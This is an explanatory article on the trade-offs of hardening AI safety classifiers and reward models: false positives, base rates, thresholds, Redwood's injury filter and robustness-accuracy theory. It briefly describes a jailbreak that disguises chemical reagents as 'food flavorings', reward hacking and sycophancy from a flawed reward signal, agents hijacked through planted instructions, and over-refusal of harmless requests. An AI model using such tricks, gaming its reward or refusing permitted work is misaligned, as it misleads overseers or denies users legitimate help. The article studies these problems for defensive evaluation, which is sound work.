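# What robustness costs: false positives, lost accuracy and computing overhead in hardened classifiers and reward models

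## What hardened classifiers and reward models are, and how they can cost more than they save

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to pick the best of its outputs. Either can be right on nearly all ordinary inputs and still fail badly when somebody searches for inputs it gets wrong. Developers *harden* a model by training or configuring it to stay correct under such a search.

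Hardening usually has drawbacks in ordinary use. A hardened classifier may block harmless requests, a hardened reward model may rank honest answers less accurately, and the extra checks take computing power. If attacks are rare or do little harm, these drawbacks can outweigh the benefit.

### Safety classifiers and the people who attack them

A safety classifier takes a request to a chatbot, the chatbot's response, or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score passes a set level, the system blocks the exchange. The AI company Anthropic, for example, wants its Claude models to help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesising Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Anthropic wrote rules of this kind, generated artificial examples from them, and trained its classifiers on those examples.

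A system can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company's Fable models run safety checks on every request and on the files and search results the model takes in. Most flagged requests then go to a less capable model, an arrangement known as *fallback*.

Users attack safety classifiers to get outputs that the classifiers block. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a *universal* jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain. In one attack Anthropic describes, testers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so a classifier that checked only the response had little evidence that it was harmful.

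Attacks like this predate chatbots and are often cruder. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, some by people in masks and some with deepfakes. NIST also cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had disguised by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by any clever optimisation.

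### Reward models and the training that exploits them

People cannot grade the enormous number of answers that a language model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict the grades. The usual data are pairs of answers to one prompt, with a note of which answer a human preferred. If s(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the standard method, which Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, set out, minimises the average of

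−log σ( s(x, preferred) − s(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The function σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give the preferred answer a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it about 88%. Training therefore widens the difference between the two scores wherever humans had a preference. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

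In April 2025, many ChatGPT users saw the effects of a faulty reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

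Nobody had attacked ChatGPT, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) therefore treats the language model under training as an adversary of the reward model. It counts an attack as successful when a rejected answer, after alteration, outscores the chosen one. Bukharin and colleagues found that some leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation, or with random text in the middle.

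### Adversarial training

The main method of hardening, for classifiers and reward models alike, is *adversarial training*. It runs as a loop:

1. Train the model on ordinary labelled examples.
2. Search for inputs that the model gets wrong. The searcher may be a person, a program that swaps words, or another model.
3. Give each of those inputs its correct label.
4. Add them to the training data and train again.
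5. Attack the new model, and repeat until the attacks stop working or the money runs out.

Most of the difficulty is in steps 2 and 3. An attack on an image classifier typically changes the pixels too slightly to alter what the picture shows, so the old label still holds. In text, changing one word can turn a harmful sentence into a harmless one, so the old label may no longer hold. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter to keep physical injuries out of machine-written stories. They paid contractors to write sentences that fooled the filter and paid others to confirm that each sentence did describe an injury.

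Bukharin and colleagues created training pairs without human labels. They trained an attacking model to write answers that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. They then paired each of these answers, marked as rejected, with an ordinary answer marked as preferred. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch, and after two rounds their attack no longer worked. This is a good result against one attack, but it doesn't show whether a different attack would work.

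The loop teaches a model about the attacks that somebody ran. NIST notes that training on stronger attacks produces more resilient models, but that these models are usually less accurate on unaltered data and cost more to train. A few months after Redwood Research published its injury filter paper, the lead author, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the classifier was not adversarially robust and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. He suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to spot signs of the particular attacks in its training data. "Hardened" therefore describes what a developer did to a model, and how well the model resists attack has to be measured separately.

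### Counting the errors

The basic measurements are counts. For example, a hypothetical service might receive 10,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier classifies each harmful request twice, first as originally written and then after an attacker has reworded it within a stated limit, such as ten changed words.

| Requests | Number | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,900 | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 |
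| Harmful, as first written | 100 | 95 | 5 (false negatives) |
| Harmful, after rewording | 100 | 40 | 60 (false negatives) |

A *false positive* is a harmless input that the classifier flags, and a *false negative* is a harmful input that it lets through. The false positive rate here is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The false negative rate is 5% on the original harmful requests and 60% on the reworded ones.

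*Clean accuracy* is the share of correct decisions on inputs that nobody has altered to fool the model. Here it is 9,797 out of 10,000, or just under 98%. *Robust accuracy* is the share of correct decisions on inputs that an attacker has altered within a stated limit, and it is 40% on the reworded requests. Robust accuracy depends on that limit, since an attacker who may change twenty words will do at least as well as one who may change ten.

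Clean accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when harmful requests are rare. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 99% on this traffic, better than the one in the table. Even with a false positive rate of 2%, about two thirds of the flags on an ordinary day (198 of 293) are on harmless requests.

The *threshold* is the score above which the classifier flags a request. A *conservative* threshold is a low one, so the classifier flags requests on weak evidence. This lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Developers can change the threshold without retraining the classifier.

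Hardening the same invented service could do more harm than good. Suppose adversarial training raises the number of reworded harmful requests it catches from 40 to 80 in every 100, but doubles false positives from 198 to 396. If all 100 harmful requests are reworded, the service stops 40 more of them and adds about five false positives for each. If only ten are reworded, it stops about four more and adds about fifty false positives for each. Annoying fifty users is easily justified if it prevents a weapon, but not if it only prevents a rude limerick.

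### The high-stakes setting

Some failures are so bad that the aim is to avoid even one. Ziegler and colleagues described this case formally, in a way that helps in thinking about the downsides of robustness because it measures safety and usefulness separately. The description has three parts.

There is a baseline system π, which takes an input x and produces an output y. There is a catastrophe test c(x, y), which gives the answer yes or no. And there is a measure of average quality,

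R(π) = E[ r(x, π(x)) ],

where r scores a single output and E is the average over ordinary inputs. The task is to turn π into a new system that produces catastrophes far less often, on ordinary inputs and on hostile ones, while R stays close to where it was.

In this setting, the catastrophe test is reliable but too slow or too expensive to run on every output in use. Otherwise a developer could run it each time and discard the failures. In the conference version of the paper, Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a developer who might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions after release. A trained classifier is a cheaper substitute, but it makes mistakes that the test would not. Adversarial training is an attempt to find those mistakes before release.

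In the story task, π was a language model that added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt. A catastrophe was an added sentence that introduced a new injury or made an existing one worse. The filtered system drew sentences from the language model until the classifier accepted one. Quality was how often human raters preferred the filtered system's sentence to an unfiltered one, so 50% meant no loss.

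In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Ziegler said the team measured quality because a classifier could otherwise pass by calling everything unsafe. He also thought quality was a better-motivated measure than the false positive rate alone. When the filter wrongly rejects a harmless sentence, the system samples another, and the reader of the story may lose nothing. The team could therefore set a very conservative threshold with little loss of quality. But when a safety classifier wrongly blocks a student's chemistry question, the student gets no replacement answer. The same false positive rate can therefore do almost no harm in one product and a lot in another.

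### The costs, and two questions about them

Hardening can increase false alarms, which users see as refusals of harmless queries. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, trained on examples from written rules, raised such refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Hardening can also lower clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with. It can distort rewards when a reward model that resists manipulation also marks down good answers, because the language model trained on its scores learns to avoid them. Running checks at each use adds computing overhead, and those same Anthropic classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed without them. A developer may also block a whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety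 margin" of requests that were very probably harmless.

Hardening often has these drawbacks, but not always. Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training could make reward models and search models both harder to fool and better at their ordinary tasks. This raises the question of whether the drawbacks shrink as models, training data and computing budgets grow. A more capable classifier might distinguish homework from weapons work more precisely and so need less margin for error, but it might also face more capable attackers.

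The other question is whether developers will accept the drawbacks that remain. NIST advises organisations that they cannot maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness together and must set priorities. Competition affects those priorities. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler used the term *alignment tax* for the performance lost in exchange for safety, and he worried that a high tax gives developers a strong incentive to cut corners.

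## How a cautious threshold trades missed harms for false alarms

Lowering the threshold is the easiest way to make a safety classifier stricter. The number of false alarms this adds depends on how much the scores of harmless and harmful inputs overlap.

### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for harmful requests follow another centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. If t is the threshold, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

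false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

false negative rate = Φ(t − 3)

| Threshold t | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |

As the threshold falls, each additional harmful request caught comes with more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.0 catches 15 more of every 100 harmful requests and adds fewer than two false alarms per 100 harmless ones. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 catches fewer than two more per 100 harmful requests and adds 15 false alarms per 100 harmless ones. A developer who wants almost no misses has to use the lowest thresholds in the table.

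Attackers can worsen this trade-off by disguising harmful requests so that they score lower. If rewording shifts the centre of the harmful curve from 3 to 1.5, a threshold of 1.0 misses 31% of harmful requests instead of 2.3%. To get back to 2.3% by moving the threshold alone, the developer would have to lower it to −0.5, which would flag 69% of harmless requests. A classifier that separates the curves better can reduce both kinds of error. With the harmful curve centred on 4, the developer can miss 2.3% of harmful requests while flagging only 2.3% of harmless ones.

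The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If p is the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage from letting a harmful one through and N the nuisance of blocking a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × N. If H is ten thousand times N, that means blocking any request with more than about a one in ten thousand chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests near that threshold will be harmless, but blocking them is still correct if the estimates of p and H are reasonably accurate.

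### When almost everything is harmless

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common harmful inputs are as well as on the classifier's error rates, and people tend to overlook this when they judge a test by its accuracy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through an example for software that watches computer systems for break-ins. A small site produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

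Catching fewer intrusions mattered much less. At the stricter false positive rate, cutting detection from 100% to 70% lowered the share of alarms that were real only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limited these systems. He also expected operators to learn to ignore the alarms. He cited studies of power stations and paper mills where operators had lost faith in their equipment at lower false alarm rates than he assumed.

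The same formula applies to a chatbot. Write π for the share of exchanges that are harmful, T for the share of those that the classifier catches, and F for the false positive rate. Then

share of alarms that are real = πT / ( πT + (1 − π)F )

false alarms per real one = (1 − π)F / πT

If 10 in a million exchanges are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of them catches 9.5 on average. With a false positive rate of 0.38%, the size of the rise in refusals from Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, it also flags 3,800 harmless exchanges, or 400 for each harmful one it catches. At 0.05%, a figure from a later Anthropic system, it flags 500 harmless exchanges, or about 53 for each harmful one it catches. To reach one false alarm per harmful exchange caught, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000. The ratio of false alarms to correct flags depends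 heavily on the assumed number of harmful exchanges. With a thousand per million instead of ten, the ratio at 0.38% drops from 400 to four.

Whether 400 to one is intolerable depends on what happens to the alarms. If staff read each one, it probably is, for the reason Axelsson gives. If the system blocks automatically, no one tires of reading alarms, and a legitimate user's chance of being blocked is the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on how common attackers are. The ratio still measures how many false alarms the system raises for each attack it catches.

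Tests of detectors for hijacked AI agents often ignore the base rate, which is the share of sessions that are actually hijacked. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email or a payment service, and attackers can hijack one by planting instructions in text that it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal activity, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper also estimates how its own detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were hijacked. One of them caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others. At the 2% rate, it would raise 203 alerts in every 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be true, or 12.2 false alerts for each true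 one.

A stronger model helped, though not reliably. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. On recorded agent runs, about 10% of the monitor's alerts would be correct at the 2% rate with Llama 3.3 70B, and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a second, synthetic benchmark, the figure with Claude was only 5%.

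Other researchers have started to report results at realistic rates of harmful content. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), gives precision, the share of flags that are correct, for traffic that is 1%, 5% and 10% harmful. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases overstates precision. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used language models as judges to look for hidden intentions in other models' answers, and found that GPT-4.1's precision collapsed when only 5% of the answers contained them.

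### Long sessions and small groups

A rate per exchange also understates what a regular user meets. If each harmless exchange has probability F of setting off a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

If false alarms occur independently, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would produce at least one false alarm in 4.9% of 100-exchange sessions. At 0.38% per exchange, the share would be 32%. A developer who wanted false alarms in only 0.05% of these sessions would need a rate of about one in 200,000 exchanges.

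False alarms cluster rather than occurring independently, since someone who asks one question about toxins will probably ask several. For a given average rate, assuming independence therefore overstates how many sessions contain a false alarm and understates how many alarms each affected user sees. In the extreme case, 0.05% of sessions would consist entirely of false alarms and the rest would have none.

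Monitors that score text continuously have far more than 100 chances to err. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at every token (a word or piece of a word). Because a single token above the threshold flags the whole session, they set the threshold so that the classifier would flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. If a session were 100 independent exchanges, that limit would allow false alarms on about 0.05% of exchanges. At this setting the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used a second language model to read the text. They also trained the classifier with false alarms in mind, putting most weight on the highest-scoring tokens in each passage,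 which are the ones most likely to cause a false alarm when the passage is harmless.

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate among users whose work resembles misuse. Suppose that security researchers send 1% of a service's exchanges and that the classifier wrongly flags 4% of theirs, but only 0.01% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 0.05%. Over 100 exchanges, an ordinary user has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm, and a researcher has a 98% chance. A group's rate can be as high as the average divided by the group's share of traffic, which here would be 5%.

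Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured how large the gap can get. He trained simple classifiers on the activations of five open models, using 100 plainly harmful and 100 ordinary requests for each. He then set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. On a broad test set, the classifiers looked almost perfect, scoring a harmful request above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. They also rarely blocked anything in XSTest, a standard set of 250 harmless prompts for testing over-refusal.

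Schwarz then removed the easy contrast between topics by assembling 70 pairs of requests on the same subject and in similar form. One request in each pair sought help with something harmful and the other with legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation. The thresholds still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 out of 70 for one Llama model. Other kinds of classifier trained on the same data blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

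These were crude classifiers with tiny training sets, language models wrote the request pairs, and Schwarz labelled them himself, so the percentages are weak evidence about any commercial product. The gap between the tests is harder to dismiss. A developer who had checked only the broad set and XSTest would have had no warning. Schwarz also found that training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models where he tried it, so the activations did contain the information. Moving the threshold was not enough to recover it, since even thresholds chosen on matched pairs left an average error of 23% to 33% across the two classes.

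Abbasi and colleagues found a milder version of this among agents. The detector that would raise 12.2 false alerts for each true one flagged 12% of normal sessions but 39% of harmless sessions built to resemble attacks. If all the harmless traffic were normal sessions, 12% of its alerts would be true. If it all resembled attacks, 4% would be.

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, built a classifier that rejected a quarter of all harmless inputs. Its readers barely noticed, although the evidence above suggests that such a classifier should be useless.

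For the story-completion task described earlier, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) on a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction to write the next sentence of a story. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large (304 million parameters) to reject sentences in which someone was injured. An injury counted if it was at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, and illness and death also counted. They treated labellers' "unsure" answers as injuries in the training data, which made the classifier cautious even before anyone set a threshold.

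The first training set had 166,210 examples, about 10% of them injurious. Three rounds of attack then added

- 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand;
- 12,514 paraphrases of those, which GPT-3 produced and people labelled;
- 4,904 rewrites by contractors using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score.

To compare the rounds fairly, the team trained four classifiers on the same number of examples, replacing ordinary examples with attacks at each step. They tested all four on 100,033 new examples, 2.4% of which contained an injury.

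Drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one has a simple mathematical description. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the language model writes sentence y, and let a be the total probability of the sentences that the classifier accepts. Filtering removes the rest and scales up what remains, so an accepted sentence now has probability q(y) = p(y) / a. The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

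KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ) = Σ q(y) ln( 1/a ) = −ln a

The last step works because the ratio q(y)/p(y) is 1/a for every accepted sentence and the probabilities q(y) add up to 1.

The average number of draws, D, follows from a similar argument. The system always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − a it has to start again, so D = 1 + (1 − a)D, which gives D = 1/a. The divergence is therefore the logarithm of the average number of draws.

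| Share accepted, a | KL divergence, −ln a | Average draws, 1/a |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| 61% | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 100 |

During development, Ziegler and colleagues used thresholds that gave a divergence of 0.5, because an early check had found no significant loss of quality at that level. But the divergence depends only on how much the filter removes. A filter that removed the best half of the sentences would have the same divergence, 0.69, as one that removed the worst half. The team used human judgments for the final thresholds.

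The researchers asked contractors to choose the better sentence in pairs of unfiltered sentences written for the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. Each prompt had between 4 and 100 pairs, with more where acceptable sentences were rare. The researchers could then test any threshold on the same comparisons by discarding the sentences the classifier would have rejected and counting how often the remaining sentences had won. They chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that this win rate stayed above 48%, where 50% means no loss of quality. That threshold was about 0.002, and the classifier rejected any sentence that scored above it. They had used a threshold of 0.05 while collecting attacks.

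A direct check on 5,000 prompts confirmed the estimates. The team counted a prompt as a loss if the system failed to find an acceptable sentence in 100 attempts. This happened for 3 to 13 prompts, depending on the classifier.

| Training data | Harmless sentences rejected | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated injury rate after filtering | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 25.5% | 2 | 0.003% | 49.3% |
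| With handwritten attacks | 27.0% | 3 | 0.005% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases as well | 27.8% | 2 | 0.003% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 24.5% | 2 | 0.002% | 49.4% |

The first version of the paper says the thresholds reject a third of proposed sentences with negligible loss of quality, while the conference version by Ziegler and colleagues says they reject about a quarter of random examples. The error rates in the table imply 26% to 30%. The running system rejected more, 50% to 60% of all proposals, because difficult prompts take more draws. If the filter accepts 90% of sentences for one prompt and 10% for another, it needs about 11 draws to produce one sentence for each prompt, and most of those draws go to the second. Rejecting 50% to 60% of proposals means 2 to 2.5 draws per finished sentence.

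Difficult prompts also complicate the safety estimate because each extra draw gives the classifier another chance to accept a sentence that describes an injury, as Ziegler explained in the interview with Filan. The team therefore gave more weight to errors on prompts where the classifier accepted few sentences. With this weighting, they estimated that the unhardened classifier cut injuries from 2.4% to 0.003%, a factor of about 800. The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on two missed injuries, and its 95% interval runs from zero to 0.007%.

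Nearly all of this improvement came from the threshold. Adversarial training made no measurable difference to injuries, false positives or quality on ordinary stories. But it doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the rewriting tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

### Why rejection was so cheap

For about three quarters of prompts, the unfiltered model's first sentence would have passed anyway, so the whole loss of quality comes from the rest. Spreading the final classifier's 0.6-point loss over only those cases suggests that the replacement sentence still won about 48% of the time. A story can continue in many ways, and one safe continuation is usually about as good as another.

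Ziegler guessed that on tasks with less freedom, a developer could not be as conservative without a significant loss of performance. He agreed with Filan that winning at Go, for example, requires steering towards a narrow set of moves. The test was lenient even for stories, because it judged one sentence at a time. Ziegler thought that a whole story written through the filter would probably become boring.

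A blocked request, like the student's chemistry question, has no substitute. The user can reword it, but attackers do this too, so a classifier hardened against rewording will tend to block the second attempt as well. If the classifier checks responses instead, the system could in principle replace a blocked answer with another. This helps when the problem was a stray detail, but not when every useful answer would contain the flagged material.

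In the post announcing the results, Redwood Research noted that repeated sampling to replace rejected text might take a lot of computing power. It suggested training the language model to avoid describing injuries nearly all the time and building the classifier into it, so that the filter would rarely have to reject anything. The team estimated that filtering might then add only 0.1% to the computing power needed, but never built the system.

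### What the follow-up found

When Redwood Research withdrew the positive tone of its announcement, it also published a follow-up analysis of how the classifier scored the attacks.

The classifier had failed to learn from its adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, which flags only text scored as more likely injurious than not, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the held-out validation set, although human labellers had marked most such rewrites as injurious. The team blamed the model's small size, which limited how much it could learn from about 6,000 examples. At the final threshold of about 0.002, however, the last classifier stopped most attacks aimed at the earlier ones. Adversarial training had apparently raised these attacks' scores from extremely low to very low, which helped only because the threshold was so strict. Much of that gain would have disappeared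 in a product where rejecting a quarter of harmless inputs was unacceptable.

The classifier also still missed flagrant injuries. Using the rewriting tool, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.1% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass.

Ziegler told Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad, so much of the testing depended on ambiguous cases. He would have preferred a narrow definition of the failures that mattered and a broader one, which included them, for training. Anthropic later put a similar safety margin around biology.

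The choice of task also made the techniques hard to compare. In a comment on the announcement, one reader suggested working on problems where false positives matter as much as false negatives. The reader argued that a very low threshold would then not be enough, errors would be easier to find, and any benefit from better training would be easier to see. Ziegler replied that this might have been wise, but that his four classifiers performed about the same on ordinary stories even at noticeably higher thresholds.

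## Why training for robustness can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the loss is inherent in the problem, which would make it permanent. Others attribute it to a shortage of training data and imperfect training methods. Redwood's injury filter, however, was about as accurate on ordinary stories after adversarial training as before.

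### The loss in image classifiers

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. In the standard attack, every pixel value may change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. People looking at the altered photograph usually notice nothing. To harden a classifier against this attack, developers choose its weights to minimise

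E[ max L( f(x + δ), y ) ], with the maximum over every allowed change δ.

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output f(x + δ) gets further from the right answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on unaltered images, while adversarial training minimises it on the allowed version of each image that has the highest loss. To find that version, the training program changes each pixel's value slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, brings any value that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats. With ten such steps per image, each training update takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

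Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against attacks of increasing size and tested each classifier against attacks of the size it was trained on.

| Largest change per pixel | Clean accuracy after hardening | Robust accuracy after hardening | Robust accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
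| 4 steps | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8 steps | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 92.2%, so hardening against the largest attack lowered it by almost 13 points. Training on half altered and half unaltered images brought clean accuracy back up to 84.7% at 8 steps, but robust accuracy fell to 37.6%.

### One reliable clue and many weak ones

To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification problem simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier has to work it out from d + 1 numbers:

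- x₁ is a reliable clue. It equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The other d numbers are weak clues. Each comes from a bell curve centred on ηy with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak clue has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 of them reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 while the mean stays at 0.03y, so the average has the right sign with probability Φ(3), or 99.9%. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on this average and mostly ignore x₁, which is right 95% of the time.

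Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 2η, or 0.06. The attacker moves every weak clue by 0.06 against the label, so the centre of the average goes from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that uses the average is now right only 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 is far too small to turn x₁ from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this problem, hardening lowers clean accuracy by five points and raises robust accuracy by almost 95 points.

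A compromise between the two classifiers doesn't get far. If e is a classifier's error rate on clean inputs, Tsipras and colleagues proved that

robust accuracy ≤ e × p / (1 − p).

With p at 0.95, the limit is 19 times the clean error rate.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The 99% row illustrates the proof. On 5% of ordinary inputs, x₁ is wrong and conflicts with the weak clues. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make mistakes on only 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak clues in at least four fifths of these conflicts. The attack creates the same kind of conflict on the 95% of inputs where x₁ is right, and these attacked inputs have the same distribution as ordinary conflicting inputs with the opposite label. The classifier must therefore still follow the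 weak clues at least four fifths of the time, but now they are wrong, so it can be right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs. The other 5% of attacked inputs don't raise this limit, because there x₁ and the weak clues agree on the wrong answer.

The bound applies to every classifier, even one trained on unlimited data. It holds only if the reliable clue is imperfect, there is no second reliable clue to check it against, and the attacker can reverse all the weak clues at once.

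Tsipras and colleagues found some signs of the same mechanism in real images. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that had almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. When the team used ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels, the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the theory predicts. A linear classifier for two digits is much simpler than a modern network, so these results may not carry over.

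*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* objects that the attacker in this problem does not produce proper adversarial examples (2018).

In the example above, a typical attacked input whose true label is +1 has a reliable clue that favours +1 by 19 to 1, but altered weak clues that favour −1 by about 66 million to 1. Anyone who knew the distribution, but not that the input had been altered, would choose −1. The objection is that the attack has therefore changed the right answer, which a tiny change to a photograph of a cat does not do. Tsipras and colleagues count the original label as correct because it was set before the attack. Their bound follows from that definition, but how far it applies to photographs depends on whether photographs have fragile clues that are more accurate than the robust ones.

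### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the mistakes a classifier makes under attack into two groups:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any alteration. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed alteration can push across the nearby decision boundary, where its answer changes. The two add up to the total error under attack, because every input that fails under attack belongs to exactly one of these groups.

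Zhang and colleagues give an example where reducing natural error increases robust error, and vice versa. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes as wide as the largest allowed change. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can push any input into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because attacks can't change its answer.

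Their training method, TRADES, minimises

E[ L( f(x), y ) + β × max L( f(x), f(x′) ) ],

where x′ is any allowed alteration of x and β is a weight that the developer chooses. (The paper writes it as 1/λ.) The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises any difference between the output for an image and the output for its worst alteration, which moves the boundary away from the data. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on CIFAR-10. Subtracting robust from clean accuracy in their results gives the boundary error.

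| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 51.9% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

The weight works rather like the threshold of a safety classifier, except that changing it requires retraining. The first increases in the weight improve robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. Going from 2 to 5 adds 2.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5.

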